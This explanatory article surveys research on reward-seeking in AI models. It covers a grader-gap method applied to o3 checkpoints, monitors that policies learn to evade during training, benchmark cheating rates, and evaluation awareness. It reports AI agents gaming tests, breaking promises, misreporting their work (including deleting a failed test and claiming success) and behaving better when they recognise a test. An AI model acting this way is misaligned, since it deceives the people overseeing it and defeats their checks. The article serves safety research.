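Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader and observing whether its behaviour follows. One of their tests used list comprehensions and for-loops, two ways of writing the same operation in Python:

1. The researchers generate documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, in which graders reward comprehensions but the developer prefers for-loops.
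2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents.
3. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The difference between the copies is the grader gap:

grader gap = rate(grader rewards f, developer prefers the opposite) − rate(grader rewards the opposite, developer prefers f)

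Here f is the feature, and each rate is how often that copy's output shows f. The table gives three invented examples.

| What the model follows | First copy uses comprehensions | Second copy uses comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
| The developer | 30% | 80% | −50 points |
| Its own habit | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Testing a single copy of the model would not be enough. If it starts writing comprehensions after reading that graders reward them, it may have inferred that users want them too, or the documents may have made it more likely to use comprehensions just by mentioning them. The researchers made these explanations much less likely by teaching one copy that the grader and another authority have opposite preferences, and teaching a second copy the same preferences swapped. They taught these beliefs through fine-tuning because models may not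 accept claims in a prompt as true.

A gap of zero doesn't prove that a model ignores its grader, since a model that gave the grader and the developer equal weight would also score zero. The researchers therefore repeated the test, replacing the developer with other authorities, including the user and a fictional EU regulation.

### The o3 checkpoints

The team applied the method to several checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap on three harmless features of coding style trended upwards from early to late checkpoints. The gap stayed small when the documents put two other authorities in conflict. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

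The researchers then tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't finish the work without it. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the rates at which two checkpoints broke the promise:

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
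| Earlier checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. It would therefore have scored higher on a test that it recognised as a test of honesty, although it broke its promise more than twice as often under the other belief. The change between checkpoints was similar in a second task, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

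The team tested the measure on models with known dispositions. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards. The trained model's average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that Redwood considered a weaker hacker. The team also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy sided most strongly with the authority it had learned to please.

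The 87% figure doesn't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, because safety training could have changed the result. But unmodified gpt-oss-120b is a released model, and its gap of 33 points suggests that some reward-seeking remains at release, at least on matters as trivial as coding style. The planted beliefs show what a model would do if it were convinced that its grader wanted something, but not what it believes without them or how often it considers the grader in ordinary use. Reading many documents about graders may also make a model pay more attention to graders. The measure also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification.

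### Training for beneficial traits

A month earlier, another OpenAI team, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), had reported in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that reinforcement learning could make good behaviour spread. They wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. They mixed a small amount of this data into ordinary reinforcement learning and compared the resulting model with one trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computation.

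The model with the trait data did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which included tests of deception, reward hacking and health advice. Trait data from health conversations alone still improved results on tests of deception and reward hacking outside health, and trait data that excluded health and science still improved results on health. The model with the trait data was harder to push into bad behaviour with prompts that told it to adopt a harmful persona, but it responded to helpful prompts as well as the comparison model did.

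These results show that reinforcement learning doesn't have to make behaviour worse, but they don't rule out reward-seeking. A reward-seeker trained on this data could learn that graders usually reward honesty, and would then do well on most tests of honesty. An experiment with harmful fine-tuning is harder to explain as reward-seeking. After both models were trained on bad medical advice, the beneficial model's behaviour outside health worsened far less than the comparison model's. A model that simply followed the latest training signal should have worsened more. However, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the protection may come from reinforcement learning in general. Jagadeesh and colleagues call the result preliminary for this reason.

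### Penalising cheating during training

A more direct remedy is to have a monitor look for cheating during training and subtract reward when it finds any. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this on Qwen3-4B in a programming environment with a flaw that let the model bypass the tests. The monitors were LLM judges and probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state. With a simple penalty for whatever the monitor flagged, most runs still ended in hacking because the policy learned to cheat in ways the monitor missed.

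A monitor's accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well it would work. The researchers simulated monitors that gave correct verdicts except for random errors 10% or 30% of the time. These worked as well as or better than real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for a policy to exploit. Adding easier problems also reduced hacking, presumably because honest attempts then succeed more often. With better-designed monitors, some runs in two other environments, medical chat and biography writing, ended with no more hacking than before training. These results come from a small model that answered without written reasoning, so larger models may respond differently.

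### How often current models cheat

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The same month, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time, but more than a third of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. The success rate without cheating was 26.1%.

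Telling the models not to cheat, with a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when told not to. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so one more case of cheating raises a model's rate by more than 4 points, and some of these increases may be due to chance.

By December the best results were much lower. The AI security company Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers cheating by 20 models on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, one agent that had to free space in shared file storage deleted a large file that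 another team was still using. The table combines the tracker's figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
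| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't train on them. OpenAI got a similar result in its own simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, where GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the drop to changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning.

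Rates this low hold only for the conditions of the test. Vaid (2026) tested teams of agents built from six frontier models in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Having an AI reviewer reject the cheat gave limited protection, since 34% of agents still cheated afterward. Cheating also carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents that had seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

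### Better values or better guesses

Measured cheating could fall because training has made models more inclined to do tasks properly, or because models have become better at guessing when a grader is looking for cheating. Suppose a model cheats on 30% of tasks when it sees no sign of a test, and never cheats when it recognises one. If it recognises none of the tests, its measured rate is 30%. If a successor with the same tendencies recognises 90% of them, its measured rate is 3%, although the two models behave identically in ordinary use. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated limits what its results for Astra show.

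The two explanations make different predictions:

| Test | Better values | Better guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plant opposite beliefs about the grader | Behaviour hardly changes | Behaviour follows the grader |
| Remove every sign of a test | Cheating stays rare | Cheating increases |
| Look for faults that graders seldom notice | These become rarer too | These stay common |

The first test is the most direct, and Højmark and colleagues recommend running it on checkpoints during training. A small grader gap in the newest models would be much stronger evidence of better values than a low rate of cheating.

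For the second, a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 gives some reason for concern. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests in an environment designed to tempt models into a shortcut. Adding one line to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line only reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. The line may have worked partly as a reminder to behave well, much as the instructions in the cybersecurity study did. A useful control would be a line saying that the benchmark measures only the final score. Fable 5.2 also cheated less than Fable 5.1 without the added line, but because the trap was obvious, this fits either explanation. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment for this comparison, and peralice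 calls the findings tentative.

Researchers can also study how models behave in real use, where there are no signs of a test. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real programming sessions and found that agents seriously misreported their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the set of tests had been converted. Repeating the study on successive models would show whether cheating falls as fast in ordinary work as it does in tests.

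The evidence so far on the third test favours better guesses about the grader. When peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a wider set of environments, the model at first seemed almost never to cheat in most of them. A closer look at runs that the grader had marked as cheating showed that the model had described its solutions falsely, giving numbers that differed from those in its code. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 frontier agents to review collections of files. In two thirds of runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four fifths of those it didn't tell the user. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in these misreported runs as in runs that covered every file. The finding shows that low cheating rates can coexist with unreliable accounts of the work. It doesn't show why, because careless summarising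 could produce the same reports without any guess about a grader.
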